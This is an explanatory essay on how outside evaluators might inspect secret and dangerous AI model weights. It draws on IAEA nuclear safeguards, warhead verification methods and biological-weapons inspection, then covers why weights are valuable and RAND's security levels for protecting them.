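# Inspecting AI model weights that are both secret and dangerous: a comparison with nuclear verification

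## How nuclear inspectors check material without learning designs

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the working model. The developer (the company or state body that trains and holds the model) often keeps the weights secret, and a stolen copy of a sufficiently capable model could do serious harm. An outside evaluator may want to examine the weights, among other things.

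For more than half a century, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, has sent inspectors into plants whose owners closely guard the design of their machinery. The inspectors can usually do their job anyway, because the uranium and plutonium they need to check are mostly separate from the designs the owners want to hide. It is much less clear how this arrangement would work for AI model weights, where the file to be inspected is itself both secret and dangerous.

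Safeguards are the IAEA's measures to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Most states accept them as parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and in 2024 the IAEA applied them in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The model text for the treaty's safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under these agreements, inspectors have the narrow task of detecting in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterring it by the risk of early detection. This task does not include assessing how good a plant's machines are.

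### Counting the material

An enrichment plant is a good example of the method because it holds both a dangerous material and closely guarded machines. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need a few per cent. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or above, and a plant that makes reactor fuel could make this too if someone rearranged its piping. The uranium arrives in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, passes as a gas through long chains of centrifuges, and ends up in other cylinders, some holding the enriched product and the rest the depleted remainder, or "tails".

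Material accountancy, the checking of declared amounts against independent measurements, begins with a declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and afterwards reports every change. For each plant the IAEA settles on one or more "material balance areas". These are zones drawn so that somebody can measure whatever crosses the boundary and, when necessary, whatever is inside. The measuring happens at "key measurement points", for instance where cylinders come in, go out or sit in storage. Periodically the operator also takes stock of everything physically present, and one subtraction closes the books:

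material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Here is a year at an invented plant, in kilograms of uranium-235. The receipts correspond to about 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium.

| Entry | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 3,000 |
| Receipts | 7,100 |
| Shipments | 4,900 |
| Stock that should remain, by the books | 5,200 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 5,180 |
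| Material unaccounted for | 20 |

Twenty missing kilograms are not by themselves a cause for concern. In a store of separate, countable items, nothing should be missing, and any discrepancy calls for an investigation. But the IAEA's safeguards glossary treats a discrepancy as normal wherever a plant processes material in bulk, because every scale and every chemical analysis has some error. For enrichment plants, the glossary gives the expected uncertainty of a balance as 0.2 per cent (one standard deviation), which is about 14 kg for this plant's receipts. Even an honest operator would therefore see a gap of 20 kg or more, in either direction, roughly one year in six.

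All of this depends on the operator's numbers being true, and the inspectors' job is mainly to test them. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the routine at enrichment plants. Inspectors come monthly, or three to six times a year at short notice. At least once a year they verify the whole physical inventory, which can take ten people five days at a big plant. They check randomly chosen cylinders against the operator's records; for incoming feed, the sample is large enough to give a 50 per cent chance of detection. They weigh the chosen cylinders and measure the enrichment from outside with a gamma-ray detector. The steel wall affects the reading, so they first measure its thickness with ultrasound. Some samples go to a laboratory for chemical analysis.

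Once inspectors have verified a cylinder, they can put a tamper-indicating seal on it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. During the annual stocktaking, they also use cameras to detect whether anyone swaps one cylinder for another.

The inspectors' portable balance is much less accurate than the operator's scale. It is accurate to between 1 and 5 per cent of the total weight, while the operator's scale normally needs to be accurate to about 0.01 per cent. The ledger's precision therefore comes from the host (the inspected state, with its plant operator), and the inspectors' own weighing mainly guards against large falsehoods. In some newer plants, the IAEA has proposed taking the signal directly from the operator's scales.

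How much missing material is too much? Durst and colleagues give the goals for an enrichment plant:

- detect the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium within one year;
- detect the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within one month;
- detect misuse of the plant, such as feeding in uranium that nobody declared.

The two weights are "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadlines differ because some materials need more work to become weapon components. By the glossary's estimates, turning low-enriched uranium into metal components takes three to twelve months, while pure compounds of highly enriched uranium take one to three weeks and highly enriched uranium metal takes seven to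 ten days.

The invented plant is well within its limit. A real loss of 75 kg would be more than five standard deviations, which would be very hard to pass off as measurement error. If the unaccounted-for amount did approach 75 kg, the IAEA could re-verify cylinders and look for uranium held up in the machinery. If the figure stayed there, it could declare an anomaly and take the matter to its Board of Governors. At a plant ten times the size, with the same 0.2 per cent error, one standard deviation would be 142 kg, so a single annual balance could not distinguish a missing 75 kg from measurement error. A host could also take a little each year, which the glossary lists as "diversion into MUF", so inspectors track the running total as well. At the largest plants, inspectors have to rely more on seals, cameras and surprise visits.

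### What the host may keep to itself

Nothing in that ledger describes a centrifuge. Inspectors can get every figure in it from cylinders, before the uranium enters the machines or after it leaves them. The model agreement deliberately makes use of this by letting a state ask for a special material balance area around any process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then account for the material that enters and leaves that step without seeing inside it.

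The legal protections come in two kinds. The first is written on the assumption that inspectors will learn secrets, and it requires the IAEA to keep them. Under paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model agreement, the agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, with a narrow exception for its Board and for staff who need the information for their safeguards duties. An earlier safeguards document, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), contains a similar clause.

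Other protections limit what inspectors learn in the first place. Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to require "only the minimum amount of information and data consistent with carrying out its responsibilities". If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine it on the state's own premises. The state then does not have to physically hand over the information, as long as inspectors can readily examine it there again. In routine inspections, inspectors can go only to agreed "strategic points", chosen to provide together the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. The state can also object to a particular inspector and have its own people accompany the inspectors.

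The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a domestic version of the on-premises rule. Under its *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company can ask that a sensitive document not be physically sent to the IAEA. The company must identify the document, or the part of it, and give its full reasons. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the US undertaking to cooperate with inspectors. If it agrees to the request, it designates a place where the document stays available for inspectors to read.

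In practice, Durst and colleagues report, the IAEA typically keeps sensitive photographs and drawings at the plant, in an enclosure under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities, so neither party can get at them unnoticed. The inspector can compare the same drawing with the plant from year to year, and the state knows that no copy has gone to IAEA headquarters. Inspectors do not see some things at all. The guide advises plant designers that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal design of the centrifuge's rotors, bearings, scoops and housings.

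The model agreement also protects secrecy in one case by suspending inspection. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, and the IAEA does not verify the material while it stays in that use. The state must declare that the material will not go into explosives and keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. But the IAEA's consent to the arrangement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

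### The designs that inspectors do see

Inspectors need to learn about the plant as well as count kilograms, because accountancy covers only declared material. If a host brought in undeclared uranium, ran it through the centrifuges at night and took the product away before morning, the books would still balance. To catch this, inspectors have to know what the plant should look like and notice when it has changed.

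The host must supply design information: the plant's purpose and nominal capacity, the form, location and flow of nuclear material, the general layout of the important equipment, and the procedures for measurement and stocktaking. The IAEA needs some of this to decide where to put its measurement points. Since 1992 its Board has asked for preliminary information as soon as a state decides to build. Inspectors then check the description against the building. They may visit monthly during construction, and they re-examine the information at least once a year. In the finished plant they trace pipes and compare the equipment with reference photographs. Special rules allow them to do this in the centrifuge halls too. They have also used a laser scanner to record plants in three dimensions. Durst and colleagues warn that its images capture "intricate design details", so the data must be handled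 under strict control.

The separation between material and know-how was therefore never complete. Inspectors may measure the cylinder's contents, and the rotor is off limits, but they also see a good deal in between that they must not disclose, such as the piping. An inspector can tell from its layout whether anyone has reconfigured the plant to make highly enriched uranium, but a competent engineer can also learn from it something about how the plant works. Each host and the IAEA negotiate plant by plant what inspectors may see, in documents that can be quite detailed, and the IAEA promises to keep what they learn confidential.

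### Managed access and its two-part test

That negotiation became harder in the 1990s, when the IAEA set out to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol. In a state that has adopted it, inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours or less. They may look around, use radiation detectors, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. They may also go to some locations that hold no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, where most of what they can see is secret equipment.

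The Protocol provides for managed access, an inspection arranged to shield sensitive information while still letting the inspector reach a credible conclusion. Under Article 7, the host can ask for arrangements "to prevent the dissemination of proliferation sensitive information", "to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information", or to meet safety and physical protection requirements. But those arrangements "shall not preclude the Agency from conducting activities necessary to provide credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

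Taken together, the halves make a test for any way of giving an inspector access to something sensitive:

1. Does the arrangement keep the protected information from spreading?
2. Can the inspector still reach a credible answer to the question that prompted the inspection?

An inspection arrangement has to protect design secrets and still let inspectors check what they need to. Keeping drawings on site under joint seal does both, because inspectors can consult them there. A casing around a centrifuge rotor also does both, because it hides the rotor and inspectors don't need to see it. Locking the building would protect the secrets but prevent the inspection.

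The halves are not equal, either. The host may ask for protection, but only within the limits that the second half sets. Durst and colleagues note that if a host conceals too much, the IAEA may fail to meet its objectives, and the matter can end up before the Board, typically with another visit to follow. The IAEA's glossary lists the inability to attain a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly "regardless of the reason". A host with a perfectly good commercial reason for secrecy still does not get a clean finding by default. (Durst and colleagues also tell plant designers that the host must flag managed access in advance. The Protocol is looser: the state "may" identify such places when it files its declaration.)

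Article 7 covers trade secrets and dangerous secrets in a single sentence, so the nuclear system has already had to deal with information that is both, such as a centrifuge design that could help a competitor make money or help someone else build a bomb. The second half of the article works as a test only because everyone knows beforehand what the inspector is looking for, and can argue about whether a given screen or locked door gets in the way. For an AI model, someone first has to specify what the evaluator is supposed to find out.

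### What model weights are

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. Its code sets the order of the steps, mostly multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers used in those steps, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out more or less random. The training program repeatedly feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, declines certain requests or works through problems at length. Practically everything the developer paid for in training ends up in the weights.

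To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its processors, usually several specialised chips working together. The program cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and processes the lists layer by layer. This produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. People who use a model through a website only send and receive text, while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Anyone who has the weights, the code (which is much shorter and often easy to reconstruct) and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

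Model weights are stored as ordinary files. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A copy works exactly as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original intact, so a stocktaking that could show 75 kg of uranium missing from a plant would not show that a developer's weights had leaked.

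## Nuclear and biological cases where the inspected object was itself secret

Hosts rarely mind if an inspector learns what is in a cylinder of uranium, but they mind a great deal about centrifuge halls, nuclear warheads and the microbes that drug companies grow in tanks. Outsiders have wanted to inspect all three. Centrifuge halls are the least like model weights, because the secret machines are separate from the uranium passing through them. In a warhead, the dangerous material and the secret design are part of the same object. A microbe can also reproduce, so a sample can be used to grow copies.

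### Centrifuge halls

Checking cylinders can't rule out that a host has reconnected its cascades (groups of centrifuges linked by pipes) to make uranium fit for a bomb. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) listed what an inspector with access to the cascades might find: undeclared feed cylinders, hidden stocks of product or tails, altered piping, and highly enriched uranium. They wrote that ruling out highly enriched uranium mattered most because the other materials can't go directly into a nuclear explosive.

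The owners of centrifuge technology did not want inspectors in their plants. According to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, disagreements among governments and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had delayed a common approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 six countries with the technology (the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on one. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, joined them. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) reports that the members wanted verification to be as effective as possible, with as little risk as possible that inspectors would acquire sensitive technology, while limiting the burden on operators and the demands on the inspectorate.

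These aims conflict, and the members weighed them differently. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme and tried to agree on a single position. Walker, using documents released by the American, British and German governments, found that the three partners had great difficulty doing so in the first year and sometimes failed. By late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own inspection agreement for the plant at Almelo.

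Gordon and colleagues wrote their paper as an American contribution to these talks, using a plant then planned for Ohio as the example. They started with 290 combinations of instruments, locations and degrees of access, and narrowed them down to ten candidate strategies. In one arrangement they considered, plant staff would carry the inspector's sealed radiation detector from point to point in the hall while the inspector waited outside for the readings. Inspections would then need no significant advance notice, since the host would have nothing to cover up. But the inspector would need some way of knowing where the detector had been and whether the staff had used it properly at each point. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the most technically difficult and possibly impracticable. They also saw no similar way to delegate the visual check of the pipes, so an inspector would have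 to go in to do it.

The project concluded on 4 February 1983. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the work as two and a half years of intensive study. Inspectors would have "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, along with their usual work outside. Durst and colleagues report that in practice this means 4 to 14 visits a year, with entry typically within two hours of the request. According to Laughter, the members considered two hours long enough for the operator to protect proprietary information, but too short to remove all the evidence of illicit production.

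Inside, inspectors look for unreported feed or withdrawal equipment and for reconnected cascades. They need to be able to walk the whole hall. They can take wipe samples and hold a detector against the main pipes. In principle, the rules also let them draw gas samples from the cascades, but hosts seldom allow it, so inspectors sample elsewhere. The host may cover instrument displays that would reveal operating conditions.

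The host also generally keeps video cameras out of the hall unless the national authorities specifically permit them. A camera would record more than an inspector could remember, and the recording could leave the plant. Inspectors do compare the hall with reference photographs, but these stay at the plant under joint seal.

The project recommended a "go/no-go" test to check the uranium itself. The test is meant to verify that the product gas is below 20 per cent enrichment, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a conference paper on the instruments. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, which a detector can pick up through the wall of a pipe. A strong signal could mean highly enriched gas or just a lot of gas, so the instrument also has to measure the total amount of uranium, using a small radiation source. It then needs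 to report only whether the gas is above or below 20 per cent. A plant making 4 per cent fuel gets the same "go" as one making 3 or 5 per cent, so the inspector learns little beyond what the host had already declared.

Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay*, wrote that the IAEA was still using this settlement's basic approach 26 years later, with some enhancements. They also wrote that the project had left a gap by not dealing with undeclared feed. If a host used such feed to make extra low-enriched uranium, every go/no-go reading would still be correct, and the host could then enrich the uranium to 90 per cent at a second plant. That plant could be smaller and easier to hide, because going from 3.5 to 90 per cent takes only about a third of the enrichment effort of starting from natural uranium. The IAEA has since tried to close this gap with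 randomised inspections and a "mailbox" to which operators submit declarations about cylinder movements.

Larger plants have created another problem, because a host could make large amounts of weapons-usable uranium between inspections. Under the assumptions in Goldston, Walker and Glaser's *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a host that rearranged one-eighth of a big plant could produce 17 significant quantities a month, or roughly one every two days. Even 14 visits a year leave an average gap of nearly four weeks. In its guidance for plant designers, the IAEA has described weaknesses in the 1983 model and measures to compensate for them.

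Still, the project shows that a host can let inspectors into a room full of secrets if the evidence they need is separable from those secrets. Inspectors can measure enrichment from the gas in the pipe without seeing the rotor inside its casing. A model's output is the closest equivalent to that gas, but no detector can measure from it a level of danger comparable to 20 per cent enrichment. The two-hour rule also depends on the equipment being too heavy for a host to repipe a cascade in that time, whereas a developer could load a different set of weights in minutes. Someone who copied a weight file would also have the whole technology, not just the fragment an inspector can remember from visiting a cascade hall.

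### Checking a warhead by its attributes

Inspectors cannot avoid the secret when they measure a warhead, because the amount, shape and composition of its material are the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what a leak could reveal, such as the ratio of explosive yield to mass and techniques for making a warhead small. This information could help another state or a terrorist group build or improve a weapon. It could also let an adversary model the owner's weapons more precisely, which might weaken the owner's confidence in its deterrent.

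For this reason among others, American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators concentrated on missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count from outside. New START, which expired in February 2026, covered only deployed strategic weapons, not warheads that were retired or in storage. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet attempted to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

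The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on part of the problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in classified shapes. Their method was attribute measurement, in which the parties agree on a few properties the object should have and the inspector learns only whether it has them. For a plutonium component, the attributes might be the presence of plutonium, an isotopic mix typical of weapons, and a mass above an agreed minimum. The initiative produced prototype equipment and a draft legal agreement but ended without a working inspection regime.

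Thresholds for attributes are hard to set. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real component contains 4 kg of plutonium and the agreed minimum is 2 kg. The low minimum hides the true mass, but it also lets the host present components with only half the plutonium and keep the rest. A minimum of 3.9 kg would let the host keep back very little, but it would practically reveal the true mass. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the object came from a weapon, because a plain lump of the right plutonium would pass too.

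Even a simple yes or no requires a detailed measurement, and a gamma-ray spectrum good enough to identify weapons plutonium also contains much other information. A device called an information barrier solves this problem by taking the sensitive measurement inside a closed system and showing the inspector only the agreed result, perhaps as a red or green light.

The host worries that the barrier secretly stores or transmits the spectrum, while the inspector worries that it shows green no matter what is in front of it. Kowitt and colleagues write that the barrier shifts the verification problem from the warhead to the barrier itself. A modern chip may have millions of components at a scale of around 50 nanometres, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can confirm that the chip contains only what it should. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose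 parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues think this would help but not solve the problem, because somebody still has to authenticate the software.

### Comparing warheads without looking at them

Template comparison avoids negotiating over thresholds. The inspector compares each object with a template, or "golden copy", a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. A good comparison should catch fakes and pass real warheads without collecting sensitive information. In a conventional template system, though, the measurements of the reference object are secret, so they also have to be kept behind an information barrier.

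In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston worked with the computer scientist Boaz Barak on a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else, to use neutrons and detectors.

A source sends neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. More neutrons get through where the object is thin or light, so the counts form a crude picture of its interior. The host knows what counts the reference object produces, and beforehand loads each detector with an agreed total, such as 1,000, minus the reference object's count at that detector.

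In an invented example with three detectors, the fake has the wrong material in the middle, so 780 neutrons get through there instead of 620.

| Detector | Count from the reference object | Loaded beforehand | Reading with a matching object | Reading with the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 620 | 380 | 1,000 | 1,160 |
| Right | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

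If the objects match, every detector reads 1,000. The inspector knew before the test that a match would give this result, so he learns from the readings only that the objects match, and nothing about the interior.

Neutron counts are random, so readings scatter around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). An excess of 160 is five times that and very unlikely to happen by chance. But the scatter could also reveal the secret. If the host always loaded exactly 700 on the left and 380 in the centre, only the neutrons arriving during the test would vary. Over many tests, the left-hand readings would scatter by about 17 (the square root of 300) and the central ones by about 25 (the square root of 620), and the inspector could calculate the hidden counts from the scatter. The host therefore has to load random numbers that average 700 and 380, with the same kind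 of scatter as the neutrons. The total then varies by about 32 in every position, whatever the object looks like.

A host could try to pass off a fake by loading the detectors to suit it. To guard against this, the inspector has the host prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, then decides at random which set goes behind the reference object and which behind the object under test. A host with a fake would need to load one set for the real object and the other for the fake. Half the time, the inspector would place the sets the wrong way round, and both objects would give bad readings. Over ten independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to about one in a thousand.

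Secrecy is guaranteed only when the objects match. If an honest host placed a real warhead slightly crooked, the readings would be uneven, and their pattern would contain information about the design. The host therefore has a strong reason to position both objects precisely.

The designers chose detectors made of a gel full of tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which remains in the gel to be counted, and the detectors have no electronics that anyone could tamper with. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the method on small blocks of steel and aluminium. They sent fast neutrons through different arrangements of the blocks and compared each with a reference arrangement. The detectors could tell the wrong arrangements from the right one. The experiment demonstrated the principle, but only on ordinary metals, not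 on a weapon.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has taken another approach, which uses the neutrons that particular isotopes absorb. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons at certain energies (resonances). Slower neutrons from a short pulse reach the detector later, so a dip in arrivals at a particular time indicates uranium-235. To hide how much there is, the host puts an "encrypting" foil in the beam with the object and does not tell the inspector the foil's thickness or composition. The inspector measures the combined effect of foil and object. He can compare the reference with the candidate because the same foil is used for both, but he can't subtract the foil's effect to find out what either contains.

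A digital recorder still held the complete pattern of arrival times, and the hosts might reasonably doubt that such a rich record contained nothing sensitive. Kowitt and colleagues therefore replaced the recorder with a circuit that has no digital chips or software. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size. The circuit lets signals through only during time windows the parties agreed beforehand, and discards everything else before anything can record it. Only 15 of the components carry unfiltered signals. A row of lights shows the count in binary.

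A test of the method at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used a foil of highly enriched uranium (91.7 per cent uranium-235) as the genuine object and a plate of depleted uranium as the fake. The fake included polyethylene to match the hydrogen in the genuine object's plastic case. One energy window covered a uranium-235 resonance, and the other covered a range where neither target has resonances. The inspector uses the ratio of the counts in the two windows, so a host can't mimic uranium-235 with a material that simply absorbs neutrons at all energies.

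The genuine object gave a ratio of 0.372 and the fake 0.482. The difference was about six standard deviations, which would occur by chance about once in a billion tries. Two measurements of the genuine object on different days agreed closely. A conventional digital recorder, which the team used only as a check, gave similar ratios.

This is good evidence that such a simple circuit can do the measurement, but the objects had simple shapes and were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The neutron source was also unstable. On one day the raw counts varied by more than 15 per cent with nothing else changed, and the main result uses only the two days without this problem. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium, on a realistic weapon component, or on a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape.

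### The instrument and the first warhead

A simpler circuit makes it easier to trust the instrument, because both sides can X-ray the components or take them apart. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still insert a tampered component at the factory or in transit. They also leave open how the parties would check the rest of the apparatus, including the detector, its power supply and the cables.

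One procedure that they take from earlier work at MIT is for the inspectors to supply several copies of the instrument. The host destroys all but two to see what is inside, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. With *n* copies, they put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at

2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The chance that one particular pair of instruments escapes destruction is 1 in 45 for ten copies and 1 in 1,225 for fifty. A host might worry more about a single doctored copy that secretly records data while giving normal readings. If the host chooses at random which copies to destroy, that copy escapes with probability 2/*n* for *n* copies, or one in five for ten. The host would then want many more copies, or a way to inspect the survivors without ruining them.

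Establishing that the first template is genuine is harder. Every comparison tests only whether two objects are the same, so if the template is a fake, the host can present a hundred matching fakes and pass every time, even though the zero-knowledge method works as intended.

The usual proposal for obtaining a genuine reference warhead is to take it from a deployed missile that inspectors choose at random. The host depends on its deployed missiles to deter attack, so it has a good reason to arm them with real warheads. It is reasonable to infer from this that the chosen warhead is real, but inspectors haven't confirmed it by measurement. A host that expected the selection could put fakes on some of its missiles. If 5 of 100 missiles carried them, an inspector who picked one at random would have a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false template. Inspectors also have to keep the chosen warhead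 sealed and under watch from then on, in case somebody swaps it.

The comparison would be almost trivially easy with model weights. Physicists need neutrons and matching foils because a warhead, unlike a file, has no exact identity that a machine can read. Software can calculate a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. Two fingerprints will match only if the files do, apart from a negligible chance of an accidental match. The problem of the genuine template remains, though, because a developer could commit to a harmless model and run another. The evaluator still needs evidence that the file with this fingerprint is the one in use.

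Nuclear and AI inspectors also need to learn different things. For a disarmament treaty, it may be enough to confirm that an object is a warhead of a known type and then watch its destruction. An AI evaluator learns much less from confirming that a model matches a reference model, because the reference model's capabilities may still be unknown. Deleting a model also achieves less than destroying a warhead, because any number of identical copies may exist elsewhere.

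### Microbes that can grow from a sample

Companies often use microbes to make drugs and industrial enzymes. They may spend years improving a strain by selecting the best mutants or altering its genes, until it produces far more than its wild ancestor. The strain is then a valuable trade secret, and every cell contains its complete set of genes.

Sampling microbes is very different from sampling uranium because microbes can reproduce. A gram of uranium taken to a laboratory remains a gram, and much of what the inspector learns from it is a figure for material accounting. A drop of liquid from a fermentation tank may contain millions of living cells, and anyone who puts a few of them in a suitable broth can soon grow a flask full, then a tank. An inspector could carry the strain out of the building without understanding it or even knowing that it was valuable.

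The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In the second half of the 1990s, its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits to relevant sites and investigations of suspected violations. Drug companies, especially in the United States, objected to letting inspectors take samples, arguing that a sample could give a competitor the production strain itself. A promise of confidentiality was less reassuring to them than to the owner of a centrifuge drawing, because a live sample does not have to be deciphered.

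Inspectors can reduce the danger by doing the analysis on the premises, with the host watching, and leaving the sample behind. They can test only for the genes of particular pathogens and report only whether those are present. They can also kill the cells first, which stops anyone from growing them but leaves DNA that a laboratory can read. Reading a whole genome was slow and expensive in 2001 but is now routine, so killing the cells protects the owner less than it once did. Each method limits what inspectors can find. A test for listed pathogens may miss one that isn't on the list, and analysis on the premises may leave no sample for a second laboratory to check if the result is disputed.

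In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. The American delegation said the text would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Commercial secrecy was only one of the obstacles. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists it alongside disputes over biodefence and export controls. Governments were protecting their own defence laboratories as well as the drug companies, and some members wanted freer trade in biological equipment in return for inspections.

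Daley also draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain how the physical nature of the technology made agreement harder. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a plant full of valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Inspectors have to look closely to tell these uses apart, which exposes many legitimate secrets. A missile silo, by comparison, is easy to recognise from a satellite. This explanation doesn't depend on microbes being able to reproduce. Negotiators might have failed to agree even if every sample had been inert, so we can't tell from the history how much difference sampling made by itself.

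Even so, the production strain is the closest precedent for model weights, because handing over a small sample can transfer the working organism itself. A thief who takes a strain faces two difficulties that someone copying a weight file does not. Microbes mutate as they multiply, and the thief may also need to know how the company feeds them, controls the tank and purifies the product.

The other difference is what inspectors are looking for. In an honest drug factory, the secret strain is normally harmless outside the business. Inspectors check whether the factory also contains something it shouldn't, such as anthrax, and a test for anthrax needn't reveal anything about the company's own microbe. An AI evaluator examines the developer's own product, and even if the developer is honest, any dangerous ability is in the same weights that make the model worth selling.

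## What makes model weights a secret, a hazard and an object of evaluation

Model weights can be a secret, a hazard and an object of evaluation at once, but they don't have to be all three, so it helps to define each role separately.

Weights are a secret if the developer stands to lose something valuable if an outsider obtains them. They are a hazard if someone with a copy could use it to cause serious harm. They are an object of evaluation if an evaluator is trying to learn about the weights themselves, rather than about the product built around them or the developer's behaviour. Weights can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

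### What the developer would lose

Weights are valuable mostly because they are expensive to produce. A report on securing weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Such figures can omit much of a developer's spending. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. To reproduce a set of weights, a rival would need the computing power, the data and the developer's improvements to the training method, none of which it needs if it has a copy of the file.

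The file also reveals much of the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect. An engineer can infer this from the dimensions of the tables that hold the weights, because those dimensions have to fit the model's calculations. RAND did not think the architecture was easy to hide anyway, because many employees need to know it and one of them could leave with it memorized.

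The weights reveal much less about how the developer produced them, although access to them can expose some of the developer's innovations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), treats this knowledge as a secret of its own. It defines "algorithmic insights" as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way of cleaning training data, a cheap method of improving a model after its main training, or a trick that makes it run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance every eight months.

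Someone who steals weights gets a working model immediately, while someone who steals an insight may be able to improve every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made any language model it trained much more useful.

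The two secrets also leak in different ways. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas were compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. So an evaluator who tests a model remotely may learn very little about the research behind it, while one who spends a month in the developer's office could learn a good deal without access to the weights.

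### How strongly to guard them

RAND's 2024 report graded defences by which of five grades of attacker they could withstand. It drew on interviews with 32 experts. The report described 38 distinct ways of attacking, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to insights, keeping the same five grades and listing 44 ways of attacking.

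| Security level | Attacks that the defences should usually stop | An example of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and scattershot attacks by better groups | Software that watches key computers for intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | No personal devices for AI research |
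| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Networks with no outside connection; strict travel rules |
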